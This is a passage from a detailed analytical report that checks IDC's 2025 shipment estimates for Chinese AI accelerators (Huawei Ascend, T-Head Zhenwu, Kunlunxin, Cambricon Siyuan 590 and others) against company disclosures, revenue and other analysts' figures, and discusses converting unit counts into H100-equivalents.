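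Bloomberg's account is better evidence, because it came from people who described Huawei's plans and does not appear to depend on SemiAnalysis. It supports the timing in IDC's figures, which put about 500,000 of the 812,000 units in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had trouble shipping 910Cs for much of the year, then improved output over the summer.

A total between 700,000 and a little over 800,000 is plausible. Bloomberg's limit of about 700,000 is somewhat lower than IDC's 812,000, and Mizuho and Bernstein were also near 700,000. The sources disagree much more about the 910C, for which SemiAnalysis's number is more than twice Bloomberg's.

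### What Huawei has said, and what its revenue implies

Huawei does not appear to have published its total Ascend shipments for 2025, but it has given two counts of the large systems, which allow a partial check on the number of 910Cs.

Xu said on 18 September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs. At 384 chips each, 300 systems would hold about 115,000 910Cs. A year later Huawei put the number of 910C systems at more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If every system was full, 1,000 systems would hold about 384,000 chips, but that count includes systems deployed in 2026.

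If Huawei shipped 609,000 910Cs in 2025 alone, at least 225,000 of them were outside those 1,000 systems as late as September 2026. Some could have gone into smaller servers, and others may have been waiting for installation. There could also be quite a few more systems, since the reported figure is "more than 1,000". The higher estimates are therefore still possible, but the counts fit Bloomberg's 300,000 more easily.

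Revenue also supports this. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times sources cited by Reuters. Dividing that by 812,000 gives about $9,200 per unit, which seems low if three-quarters of the units were 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H20, a much weaker chip than the 910C, sold for $10,000 to $13,000 that year.

A rough calculation shows how much the product mix matters. Epoch AI puts the average 2025 price of Cambricon's Siyuan 590, which is slightly weaker than a 910B, at about $8,500. Suppose that Huawei charged the same for a 910B and twice as much for a 910C:

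| Split of 812,000 units | Revenue on all units | Revenue without 100,000 910Cs kept for Huawei's own use |
|---|---|---|
| 203,000 910B and 609,000 910C | $12.1 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 512,000 910B and 300,000 910C | $9.5 billion | $7.8 billion |

The last figure is close to the reported $7.5 billion, but the match depends on guessed prices. Huawei may have sold the 910C for much less than twice the price of a 910B. The Financial Times' sources may also have left out some sales, or Huawei may have recorded some of the revenue after 2025.

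The 812,000 may also include chips outside the 910 series. IDC's server definitions set no minimum performance, and Huawei has had a much weaker chip, the Ascend 310, since 2018. If IDC counted cards that use it, the number of 910Bs and 910Cs would be lower, which would help explain the low revenue per unit and help reconcile IDC's count with Bloomberg's limit of 1 million dies. No source gives a 2025 figure for such cards, so this is a guess.

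For most purposes, "about 800,000 units, according to IDC" is a fair way to cite Huawei's total. Epoch AI's split of one 910B to three 910Cs needs more caution, because it rests largely on one firm's forecast, and the evidence from Huawei's systems and revenue suggests fewer 910Cs. If a split is needed, a range of about 300,000 to 650,000 910Cs is better than a single figure.

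## Alibaba's 265,000 and Baidu's 116,000: products and company statements

Alibaba has published running totals of the chips T-Head has delivered, which allow a rough check on IDC's 265,000. No such total from Baidu has turned up, so the only checks on Kunlunxin's 116,000 are press reports of its revenue and one outside estimate.

### The chip T-Head shipped in 2025

Nearly all of T-Head's 2025 shipments were probably one accelerator, known in 2025 reports as the PPU, which Alibaba now calls the Zhenwu 810E.

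T-Head officially launched the Zhenwu 810E on 29 January 2026, as TechNode (2026) reported, but the chip was in use months earlier, so its launch date does not rule it out of IDC's 2025 count. In September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a table of the chips at a China Unicom data center that included the PPU, according to TrendForce. Caixin Global (2026) identifies the Zhenwu 810E as that PPU. A product roadmap published by Wccftech places the 810E in the second quarter of 2024 and lists no other model until the Zhenwu M890, two years later. A third model, the V900, is due in the third quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*.

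The published specifications compare the chip with two that Nvidia made for China:

| | Zhenwu 810E (PPU) | Nvidia A800 | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Type of memory | HBM2e | – | HBM3 |
| Speed of links to other chips | 700 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The 810E's HBM2e is an older generation of high-bandwidth memory than the H20's HBM3, so their equal capacities don't mean equal memory speed. The 810E's links use T-Head's own technology, called ICN, according to TrendForce.

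Descriptions of the chip's overall performance are vaguer. Caixin Global places it between the A800 and the H20, which is a wide range because the A800 has about twice the H20's peak arithmetic performance by ChinaTalk's conversion rates. TechNode's industry sources call it comparable to the H20 and say that "some upgraded versions" surpass Nvidia's A100. The 810E may therefore have several variants, so the 265,000 units may not all be identical.

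The evidence for the chip's identity is strong overall, since the broadcast, the roadmap and the later launch are consistent. Alibaba calls its chips GPUs, but IDC puts T-Head among the non-GPU suppliers, so a search for "T-Head GPU shipments" leads to different products from those in IDC's GPU class.

### Alibaba's running total of 470,000

On Alibaba's earnings call of 19 March 2026, chief executive Eddie Wu told investors that T-Head had shipped a cumulative 470,000 AI chips as of February 2026. In its news release that day, Alibaba (2026) wrote that T-Head had brought its GPUs into "scaled production" but gave no number. According to TrendForce's *Alibaba’s T-Head Reportedly Hits 470K Chip Shipments, Expands Amid Unclear IPO Timeline* (2026), this was the first time Alibaba had reported on the chips' progress with its earnings.

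TweakTown wrote that T-Head produced "nearly 470,000 chips", but Alibaba spoke of shipments and later in the call put them above 470,000. Citigroup analyst Alicia Yap mistakenly referred in her question to 470,000 chips shipped to external customers, but the total also includes chips that Alibaba uses itself. ChinaTalk's estimate for T-Head is also 470,000, so it is best treated as a repetition of Alibaba's number rather than a second source.

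Subtracting IDC's 265,000 for 2025 from 470,000 leaves 205,000 chips shipped either before 2025 or in the first two months of 2026. IDC's later figure of 133,000 for the first half of 2026 averages about 22,000 a month. If shipments in January and February matched that average, they totaled about 44,000, and T-Head shipped about 161,000 chips before 2025.

That is a lot for a new chip, since production normally starts slowly and then speeds up. If the 810E came out at the start of the second quarter of 2024, T-Head had nine months to ship 161,000, or about 18,000 a month. If it came out at the end of that quarter, T-Head had six months and must have averaged about 27,000 a month, more than its 2025 average of 22,000.

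A slower start in 2024 would mean that IDC's figure for 2025 is too low. The next table assumes 50,000 chips for January and February 2026, slightly above IDC's average rate, and shows what Alibaba's total then leaves for 2025:

| Shipped before 2025 | Left for 2025 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370,000 |
| 100,000 | 320,000 |
| 155,000 | 265,000 (IDC's figure) |
| 200,000 | 220,000 |

Alibaba has not said which row is right. Its statement is compatible with both IDC's number and a number 100,000 higher.

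A second running total points toward the higher numbers. In May 2026 Alibaba announced that T-Head had delivered more than 560,000 Zhenwu units, about 90,000 more than in February. T-Head had therefore delivered at least 30,000 a month over those three months or less. IDC's 133,000 for the whole half-year would leave only about 43,000 for January, February and the weeks after the May announcement. This could happen if deliveries were very uneven, but more likely IDC counts chips only when their servers ship. A chip that T-Head has handed to a server maker would then be in Alibaba's total but not yet in IDC's. While deliveries are growing, this delay would make IDC's figure for any period smaller than Alibaba's.

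IDC's 265,000 may include some of T-Head's older Hanguang inference chips, but probably not many. IDC's server definitions cover any ASIC built into a server, so they would include Hanguangs, and Alibaba's phrase "AI chips" in March could have included them too. But the May total covers only Zhenwu chips. If the March total had contained, say, 50,000 Hanguangs, T-Head would have had to deliver 140,000 Zhenwus between February and May, which is hard to believe when IDC found 133,000 in six months. Management also said on the March call that T-Head had launched the 470,000 chips "over the past two years", about as long as the 810E has existed.

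According to SMM's *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026), Alibaba reported more than 100,000 Zhenwu cards on its public cloud in May 2026. If the true number was close to 100,000, that is less than a fifth of the 560,000. The rest could be in systems that Alibaba runs for single customers, in its internal data centers, or in storage. The 100,000 figure may also be old or cautious. It is a minimum for only part of Alibaba's cloud, so it can't be used to correct the shipment count.

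The 470,000 figure is fairly reliable because Wu gave it to investors, who can hold a listed company to account for false statements. However, Alibaba has not published a breakdown by year or by product. The 265,000 figure is moderately reliable. It fits within Alibaba's total, but no Alibaba statement confirms it. If it is wrong, it is more likely too low than too high.

### Why Alibaba's accounts do not settle the matter

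Revenue per unit gave a rough check on Huawei's count, but it is a much weaker test for T-Head and Kunlunxin because both sell to their own groups.

If T-Head transfers a chip to Alibaba Cloud for RMB 40,000, T-Head records RMB 40,000 of revenue in its own accounts. When Alibaba combines the accounts of its companies, it removes the sale, because a group cannot earn revenue by selling to itself. The group counts only the money that cloud customers pay to use the chip, which is spread over several years and mixed with payments for storage, software and other services. The group's revenue would be the same if T-Head had charged RMB 20,000. No outside buyer has tested either price, and Alibaba can choose the one it prefers.

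Alibaba's March release reports revenue of RMB 43.3 billion for the whole cloud division in the December quarter but gives no separate figure for T-Head. Its May 2026 filing again describes the chips as in production at scale.

Management gave one figure on the March call, saying that T-Head's annual revenue had reached the RMB 10 billion level. This was annualized revenue, according to the Chinese original and Caixin Global. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so T-Head may have earned less than that in 2025.

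At about seven yuan to the dollar, the rate in Alibaba's release, RMB 10 billion is $1.43 billion. The average price then depends on which units one divides by:

| Units per year | Average revenue per chip |
|---|---|
| 265,000 (IDC's 2025 figure) | RMB 38,000, or $5,400 |
| 360,000 (Alibaba's pace between February and May 2026) | RMB 28,000, or $4,000 |
| 159,000 (60% of 265,000) | RMB 63,000, or $9,000 |

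The first two prices look low beside the $8,500 that Epoch AI estimates for Cambricon's Siyuan 590. The last row assumes that the RMB 10 billion excludes chips for Alibaba's own use, since management said that outside customers use more than 60% of the chips. The resulting price is close to Cambricon's, but this is only one possible reading. Those customers use the chips through Alibaba Cloud, so in many cases Alibaba may still have been the buyer. The first two prices could equally be low because T-Head charges the cloud division little more than the cost of production. T-Head also designs other kinds of chips, and if the RMB 10 billion includes those, the accelerators brought in even less per unit.

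Yap asked how the shipments reconcile with the revenue. Management repeated the two totals but gave neither a price nor a split between internal and external sales. Without these details, the revenue figure is weak evidence of how many chips shipped. It makes a total of only a few thousand or several million implausible, but it doesn't help in choosing between 265,000 and 370,000.

T-Head may have to publish more information if Alibaba lists it on a stock exchange. In March 2026, Alibaba did not rule out a listing but had no timetable for one.

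### Kunlunxin's products and its unpublished prospectus

Kunlunxin's 116,000 units were the P800 and earlier Kunlun generations, because the next chip, the M100, was not planned for launch until 2026, according to TrendForce. Baidu presented the M100, for large-scale inference, in November 2025, along with the M300, for very large models, which TrendForce said was planned for 2027.

The split of the 116,000 between the P800 and older chips is unknown. ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't show it, because it converts all 200,000 of Kunlunxin's chips to date at a single rate, as if they were one model. The split affects any conversion of the count into computing power, and also the revenue check, since older inference cards presumably sell for less.

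The best source would be a prospectus, the document that a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Kunlunxin has been preparing to list since the start of 2026, but no prospectus or other filing with its unit counts, revenue by product or average prices was public as of early November:

- In January 2026 Baidu announced that Kunlunxin had filed for a listing in Hong Kong. It filed confidentially, so the stock exchange could review the draft documents while the public could not.
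- On 7 May 2026 Kunlunxin also began the formal preparation that companies must go through before listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to DoNews' *昆仑芯*. That step made Baidu's stake public, at 57.67%.
- On 3 November 2026 Baidu denied rumors that the listing would be late. As 可杨 (2026), in *昆仑芯IPO推迟*, reported, Baidu said that Kunlunxin was still at the confidential stage and that the rules barred it from disclosing any significant unpublished information.

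According to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (June 2026), the news site The Information reported that prospective investors in Kunlunxin had been asked to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the report is right, some of Kunlunxin's sales in 2026 or later may reflect demand for its shares more than demand for its chips. The 2025 figure is probably unaffected, since Baidu announced the IPO filing only in January 2026.

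### Testing the 116,000 without a filing

Baidu's results are no more useful than Alibaba's. DoNews reports that Baidu had RMB 40 billion of AI revenue in 2025, from businesses such as cloud services, marketing and robotaxis, but gives no separate figure for chips. Baidu owns more than half of Kunlunxin and includes it in the group's accounts, so the group's revenue excludes Kunlunxin's sales to Baidu, just as Alibaba's excludes T-Head's sales to Alibaba Cloud.

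Press reports of Kunlunxin's own revenue disagree by almost a factor of two. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reports that Kunlunxin had revenue of about RMB 2 billion and a loss of about RMB 200 million in 2024, and expected revenue of more than RMB 3.5 billion in 2025. Two DoNews items from December 2025 put revenue at more than RMB 1 billion for 2024 and more than RMB 2 billion for 2025. All of these reports appeared before Kunlunxin could have closed its books for 2025.

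Dividing by IDC's count gives an average price, and dividing by a typical price gives a count. The last column uses the $8,500 estimated for Cambricon's chip:

| Reported revenue for 2025 | Average per chip if Kunlunxin shipped 116,000 | Chips it could have sold at $8,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| RMB 3.5 billion (TrendForce) | RMB 30,000, or $4,300 | about 59,000 |
| RMB 2 billion (DoNews) | RMB 17,000, or $2,500 | about 34,000 |

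Baidu's 116,000 chips would have had a very low average price based on the revenue in either report. Both revenue figures are minimums, so the true average could be higher, but revenue would have to be nearly twice the larger figure to reach Cambricon's price.

Missing sales to the parent company are a less convincing explanation for Kunlunxin than for T-Head. If the reported revenue comes from Kunlunxin's own accounts, it should include the chips sold to Baidu, because a company's accounts normally include sales to its parent even though the parent's consolidated accounts leave them out. It is more likely that Baidu paid a low price for the chips, many of the units were older, cheaper cards, or IDC's count is too high. All three could be true.

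ChinaTalk's estimate of about 200,000 chips sold to date is another check on IDC's figure. Subtracting 116,000 for 2025 leaves 84,000 for all other years. In both sets of press reports, Kunlunxin's 2024 revenue was a little over half its 2025 revenue. If the average price stayed the same, it would have shipped roughly 58,000 to 66,000 chips in 2024, leaving only 18,000 to 26,000 for all earlier years combined and any part of 2026 that ChinaTalk included. Kunlunxin ships about that many in two months at the rate in IDC's figures for the first half of 2026.

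The numbers can be reconciled, but only barely. If the chips sold in 2024 were older and cheaper on average, the same revenue would imply more chips, and the numbers would be harder to reconcile. ChinaTalk's total may be too low, or IDC's 2025 figure may be too high. ChinaTalk says that figures for Chinese suppliers can come directly from company reports. This is possible for T-Head, but without a public count from Baidu it is unclear what the 200,000 is based on, and it would be a mistake to use it to correct IDC's figure.

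The evidence for Kunlunxin's 116,000 is therefore weak. The figure is a single firm's estimate, the reported revenue fits a smaller number more easily, and the one outside estimate is barely consistent with it. IDC's figure of about 116,000 is still the best available for 2025, but citations should note that neither Baidu nor Kunlunxin has confirmed it. A public prospectus would probably resolve much of the uncertainty, especially if it lists sales to Baidu separately from sales to other customers.

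## Cambricon's 116,000 and the smaller suppliers: checking against published accounts

Cambricon is the only one of the four largest Chinese suppliers known to have published its 2025 unit sales. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives 117,436 units, slightly more than IDC's figure of about 116,000. But the report's total covers all of the company's chips and boards, so a fair comparison would exclude any that are not data center accelerators.

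### The Siyuan 590

Almost all of the accelerators Cambricon sold in 2025 were probably Siyuan 590s, also called MLU590s. Epoch AI attributes essentially all of the company's AI chip revenue since 2024 to this model. The chip has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, and SMIC makes it with a process roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometer generation. Epoch did not expect the next chip, the Siyuan 690, to reach large-scale production until the second half of 2026, so the 2025 figures should not include it.

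The identification comes from outside analysts. Cambricon's product overview lists data center cards based on the Siyuan 100, 270, 290 and 370, but not the 590. The company says it left out information that could harm its business, which may explain the omission. The older chips are unlikely to account for much of the 2025 total. The newest of the four, the 370, first shipped in bulk in 2022 (Cambricon, 2022), and a chip that had been on the market for three years is unlikely to explain why data center revenue rose from 1.17 billion yuan in 2024 to 6.48 billion in 2025.

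Published speeds for the 590 differ. The table shows four figures that Epoch AI collected, with missing values filled in by assuming the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

| Basis | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 8-bit speed (TOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| "80% of an Nvidia A100", from press reports | 250 (implied) | 499 (implied) |
| Press report of the 8-bit speed | 256 (implied) | 512 |
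| Bernstein's performance rating of 4,493 | 281 (implied) | 562 (implied) |
| Slide attributed to co-founder Chen Yunji | 345 | 690 (implied) |

Bernstein's rating multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value. Huawei's 910B, for example, gets 320 × 16 = 5,120. Dividing the 590's 4,493 by 16 gives about 281 TFLOPS.

The highest speed is 38% above the lowest. If the slide is genuine, it would be the best evidence because it would come from the company's side, but it is known only from a photo on a Chinese news site. Epoch uses 512 TOPS as its central figure and treats it as uncertain.

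### What Cambricon reported

The annual report has one line for "intelligent chips and boards". Its growth rates also make it possible to work out the 2024 figures:

| | 2025 | Growth | Implied 2024 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 127,673 | 410% | about 25,000 |
| Units sold | 117,436 | 202% | about 38,900 |
| Units in stock at year-end | 857,057 | 0.6% | about 851,700 |

Most of the 857,057 units Cambricon had in stock must be much cheaper than data center accelerators. Its data center products cost it about 2.9 billion yuan in 2025, or roughly 26,000 yuan per accelerator. At that cost, 857,057 Siyuan 590s would be worth more than 22 billion yuan, but Cambricon valued its whole inventory, including raw materials, at 4.94 billion. The cheaper products are presumably edge chips, which are small AI processors for equipment such as cameras and factory gateways. They typically use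 a few watts to tens of watts, while a data center accelerator uses several hundred or more.

Production exceeded sales by about 10,200 units, but inventory grew by only about 5,400. Cambricon does not explain what happened to the other 4,900 or so. It may have used them in its own equipment, given them away as samples or scrapped them. Even if they all ended up in data centers, they would add only 4% to the number sold.

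Two problems that complicate the other suppliers' figures hardly affect Cambricon's. IDC counts only shipments within China, but Cambricon's sales outside China were just about 67,000 yuan. Distributors brought in less than 1% of revenue, so they cannot be holding much unsold stock.

The revenue figures are somewhat more reliable than the unit counts. The auditor gave the financial statements a clean opinion, but those statements don't include the table of units, which is in the management discussion.

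### From 117,436 units to about 110,000 accelerators

Epoch AI separates the Siyuan 590s from the edge chips as follows:

1. It takes the roughly 25,000 units produced in 2024 as the number of 590s sold that year. Other estimates for 2024 were 25,000 to 26,000.
2. Subtracting those from all units sold in 2024 leaves about 13,900, which it assigns to edge chips.
3. Edge products earned 6.54 million yuan in 2024. Dividing by 13,900 gives an average price of about 471 yuan.
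4. Edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
5. Subtracting 7,200 from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.
6. Dividing data center revenue of 6.477 billion yuan by 110,200 gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan per 590, or $8,500.

IDC's 116,000 is about 1% below Cambricon's total unit sales and about 5% above Epoch's estimate for the 590 chip. Epoch got its estimate by subtracting a small correction from Cambricon's total, so the two figures count as only one confirmation of IDC's.

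The breakdown also explains why the growth rates in the annual report differ so much. Sales of all units tripled, but sales of 590s grew by about 340%, to 4.4 times their 2024 level, and their average price rose by 26%. Together, those two increases account for the growth in data center revenue to about 5.6 times its 2024 level. Using the 202% growth in all units to estimate the growth in 590 sales would miss about 40% of the increase.

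### How wrong the estimate could be

The weakest assumption is that edge chips cost the same in both years. The next table shows what happens if they did not:

| Edge chip price in 2025 | Edge chips sold | Siyuan 590s sold | Average price of a 590 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 942 yuan (twice as high) | 3,600 | 113,800 | 56,900 yuan |
| 471 yuan (unchanged) | 7,200 | 110,200 | 58,800 yuan |
| 235 yuan (half) | 14,400 | 103,000 | 62,900 yuan |
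| 100 yuan | 33,900 | 83,500 | 77,600 yuan |

Only a collapse in the price of edge chips would change the result much, and the annual report has evidence against one. Cambricon's edge revenue fell by 48% in 2025, while the cost of the edge chips it sold fell by 41%. If each chip cost the company the same as before, it sold about 8,200 of them, 41% fewer than in 2024. That implies a price drop of around 13% and leaves about 109,200 Siyuan 590s, very close to Epoch AI's number. The calculation still depends on Epoch's figure of 13,900 edge chips for 2024, but a moderate error there matters little. For instance, if Cambricon had sold only 20,000 of the 590s it made in 2024, Epoch's method would give about 107,600 for 2025.

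Cambricon's definition of a "board" may be a larger problem, because it includes universal base boards, which hold several accelerator modules and supply them with power and cooling. If Cambricon counts a base board as a unit, some of the 110,200 units are not accelerators. In the extreme case, with one base board for every eight accelerators, the total would be about 98,000 accelerators and 12,200 base boards, and IDC's figure would be 18% too high.

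The true number could also be higher than 110,200, because Cambricon's table of units may leave out the accelerators inside complete servers. The table lists only chips and boards, but Cambricon includes complete servers in its data center revenue. Revenue from the other parts of those servers would also make the average price of a chip look higher than it is.

Chip prices provide a check that doesn't depend on Cambricon's unit counts. Reporting cited by Epoch put the 590's market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan in September 2025. At those prices, Cambricon's data center revenue would equal sales of about 81,000 to 108,000 chips. Large customers probably paid less than the market price, so a number around 110,000 is still reasonable. But the price range doesn't suggest a number above 116,000, and it is compatible with the lower count that base boards would imply.

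The best single estimate for data center accelerators is about 110,000, with a plausible range from just under 100,000 to about 117,000. IDC's figure of 116,000 is near the top of that range.

### Whether IDC used Cambricon's own numbers

IDC may have seen Cambricon's figures before making its estimate, which would make the close match weaker evidence for IDC's methods. Cambricon published its annual report on 13 March 2026, and Reuters reported the IDC data on 1 April. Cambricon may also have given IDC figures directly.

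IDC seems unlikely to have simply copied its figure from Cambricon's accounts. That would have given about 117,000, or about 110,000 if IDC had removed the edge chips as Epoch AI did. For 116,000 of the 117,436 units to be accelerators, Cambricon could have sold only about 1,400 edge chips, at five times their 2024 price. IDC also doesn't seem to have used the company's total sales as its accelerator count for 2024. Epoch AI lists IDC as agreeing with its estimate of about 25,000 Siyuan 590s for that year, when Cambricon sold about 38,900 units of all kinds. IDC could still have started from Cambricon's published data and adjusted them.

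An IDC estimate for 2025 from before 13 March would help settle the question. Without one, the match supports the 116,000 figure for Cambricon but is much weaker evidence that IDC's counts for Huawei, T-Head and Kunlunxin are accurate. Cambricon's shipments are also easier to count, because it has one main product and sells almost nothing through distributors. Kunlunxin's figure is also about 116,000, but Cambricon's accounts don't make that number more reliable.

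The comparison does bear on T-Head in one way. A possible reason for the gap between Alibaba's and IDC's figures is that IDC counts a chip only when the server containing it ships. For Cambricon, there is no sign of such a delay. Spreading the 110,200 chips over 2025 in proportion to quarterly revenue, as Epoch does, gives:

| Quarter of 2025 | Revenue | Estimated Siyuan 590s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1.11 billion yuan | 18,900 |
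| April–June | 1.77 billion yuan | 30,000 |
| July–September | 1.73 billion yuan | 29,300 |
| October–December | 1.89 billion yuan | 32,100 |

If IDC counted chips three months late, its 2025 total would leave out the 32,100 from the last quarter of 2025 and include at most about 25,000 from the last quarter of 2024. That total would be no more than about 103,000, well below 116,000. Either IDC does not count with a long delay, or it treats companies that publish their sales differently from those that don't.

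Cambricon sold about 48,900 Siyuan 590s in the first half of 2025 and 61,400 in the second, according to the quarterly split. IDC's range of 90,000 to 100,000 for the first half of 2026 would mean that Cambricon's shipments roughly doubled in a year. The growth rate is approximate because the 2025 and 2026 figures come from different sources.

ChinaTalk's total of 170,000 Cambricon chips to date is compatible with these numbers. Epoch's estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 135,000. The other 35,000 could be older models or a little over two months of sales in early 2026 at IDC's rate.

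### Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX

Checking the shipment figures for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX as thoroughly as Cambricon's would require each company's accounts to show its accelerator unit sales and revenue for calendar 2025, along with the unit sales and revenue of any cheaper products in the same line.

Hygon also sells ordinary server processors, so dividing its total revenue by its accelerator shipments would give a price that is far too high. With companies that have recently prepared to list their shares, the more common mistake is comparing different periods, because the accounts in a prospectus often end partway through a year.

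The following table shows how much accelerator revenue each company would have needed in 2025 for IDC's count to be right, at the average price of a Siyuan 590 and at half that price:

| Supplier | Units implied by IDC | Revenue at 58,800 yuan each | Revenue at 29,400 yuan each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 82,500 | 4.9 billion yuan | 2.4 billion yuan |
| MetaX | 66,000 | 3.9 billion yuan | 1.9 billion yuan |
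| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,500 | 2.9 billion yuan | 1.5 billion yuan |

If a company's accelerator revenue is far below the last column, either its cards are very cheap or IDC counted too many.

Cumulative totals provide a rougher check on IDC's figures. ChinaTalk estimates that Hygon has sold 160,000 chips to date, Iluvatar CoreX had shipped about 53,000 by 30 June 2025, and MetaX's total is 25,000.

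Hygon's total is consistent with its 2025 figure. If it shipped 82,500 chips in 2025, it shipped about 77,500 in all other periods combined, including any part of 2026 that ChinaTalk covers.

Iluvatar CoreX's figures are also compatible. If it shipped its 49,500 evenly over 2025, about 25,000 fell in the first half, which leaves 28,000 of its running total of 53,000 for earlier years. The faster its sales grew during 2025, the more of the 53,000 must date from before that year. This is a weak test, though, because so many splits would pass.

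MetaX is harder to reconcile. ChinaTalk gives no date for the 25,000, but the totals it lists just before are from around mid-2025. If MetaX's is too, the company would have needed to ship another 41,000 chips in the second half of the year to reach 66,000, even if it had shipped all of the first 25,000 since January. That is far more than it had shipped in its whole history up to then. Because IDC's 4% is rounded, the second-half number could be as low as 33,000, which is still a steep increase.

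Cambricon's sales show that such growth is possible in this market. But if ChinaTalk's figure of 25,000 runs to the end of 2025 or later, it contradicts IDC's rounded share, which implies at least about 58,000 for that year alone. The two may also count different products, because IDC's definitions are broad and ChinaTalk may include only MetaX's main AI chips. MetaX's number is therefore the least certain of the three, and a filing with unit sales for the second half of 2025 would test it best.

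### The unnamed suppliers

Enflame, Moore Threads and Biren are the most likely sources of the roughly 143,000 Chinese units that Reuters did not attribute to a supplier. ChinaTalk puts their cumulative totals at 80,000 chips for Enflame, 25,000 for Moore Threads and 12,000 for Biren. The Enflame and Moore Threads totals run to about mid-2025, and Biren's probably does too.

The three companies' totals add up to 117,000 chips, fewer than IDC's remainder for 2025 alone, and some of those chips must have shipped before 2025. If half did, the three companies shipped about 58,500 in the first half of 2025, and about 84,500 of the remainder would have to come from the second half or from other companies. ChinaTalk names two more candidates, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, each with at least 10,000 units shipped in total. They are too small to make up the difference unless they also grew very quickly.

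Rounding makes the problem less serious, since the remainder could be as small as 110,000. Even so, MetaX and the unnamed group would both need a very strong second half of 2025 for IDC's figures to be right. They may have had one, as Chinese customers looked for alternatives after the H20 block. IDC may instead have counted cheaper cards that ChinaTalk leaves out. Using ChinaTalk's totals as weights to divide the 143,000 among companies would be unwise, because the totals give little indication of which companies grew fastest in the second half.

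Estimates can differ widely depending on the definition of an accelerator. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.123 million "high-end cloud AI accelerators" from Chinese suppliers in 2026, up 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million.

Cheap cards from small suppliers cannot explain the whole difference. By IDC's count, Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and the unnamed companies shipped about 341,000 units, and removing them all would still leave 1.309 million, well above DIGITIMES's 900,000. DIGITIMES must therefore also have excluded chips from the four largest suppliers or counted far fewer of them. Cambricon's accounts help narrow down the source of the difference. If its roughly 110,000 accelerators are included in DIGITIMES's figure, only 790,000 remain for all other Chinese suppliers, fewer than IDC counts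 for Huawei alone. DIGITIMES may not regard Huawei's single-die 910B as high-end, or it may have a much lower estimate of Huawei's total.

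## Converting units into computing power

One formula converts IDC's unit counts into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The 1,979 trillion is the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that uses this method, uses "dense" speeds, which are calculated as if the chip carries out every multiplication. Chipmakers often also advertise a "sparse" speed, for work in which the chip can skip some zeros. The sparse speed can be twice the dense speed, so comparing one chip's sparse speed with another's dense speed can make the ratio wrong by a factor of two.

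Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference, and the major labs also use them for training. The choice of format usually changes the ratios little, because the H100 also doubles its speed at 8 bits. For the 910C, which does not support FP8, Epoch AI's study of Huawei instead divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's, which is 989 trillion operations per second.

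### What the measure leaves out

Nvidia's H20 has a peak 8-bit speed of 296 trillion operations per second, so it counts as 0.15 of an H100 by that measure. But ChinaTalk calls it arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models, because it has very fast memory.

A simplified example shows why memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and each takes up one byte. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip reads all 40 GB from memory and performs about 80 billion operations. At the H100's memory speed of 3,300 GB per second, reading takes about 12 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds on an H100 and 0.27 on an H20, so the H20's slower arithmetic makes little difference to the total time.

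Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them but does more arithmetic for each added user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 45 users on a chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and at about 300 on an H100. Real systems reach their limits differently because the chip must also read stored data for each conversation. Arithmetic speed also matters more in training and in processing a user's prompt, where the chip can work on many tokens together.

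The conversion also leaves out the speed of the links between chips. This matters because large models run on many chips, which wait for each other's results. Epoch AI puts the 910C's link speed at about 400 GB per second in each direction, less than half that of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia advertises the sum of both directions, so comparing its headline figure with Huawei's one-way speed would make the gap look twice as large.

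Software can change how much work the same hardware does. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which an Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user. H100-equivalents also don't measure reliability. A long training run may have to stop when a single chip fails. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often complain of crashes in CANN, Huawei's software platform for Ascend chips.

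Epoch AI has since tried to fix part of the problem with an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

H100-equivalents are still the most practical measure for the 2025 shipments, because peak speeds are known or estimated for all four large Chinese suppliers' chips.

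### The ratio for each chip

ChinaTalk gives a unit count and an H100-equivalent total for each Chinese supplier. Dividing the total by the unit count gives the H100 equivalents per chip, which for the 910B is 201,798 ÷ 600,000 = 0.34. Multiplying this ratio by 1,979 gives the chip's implied 8-bit speed, which can be compared with published specifications.

| Chip | Ratio from ChinaTalk's totals | Implied 8-bit speed (trillions per second) | Range from other evidence |
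|---|---|---|---|
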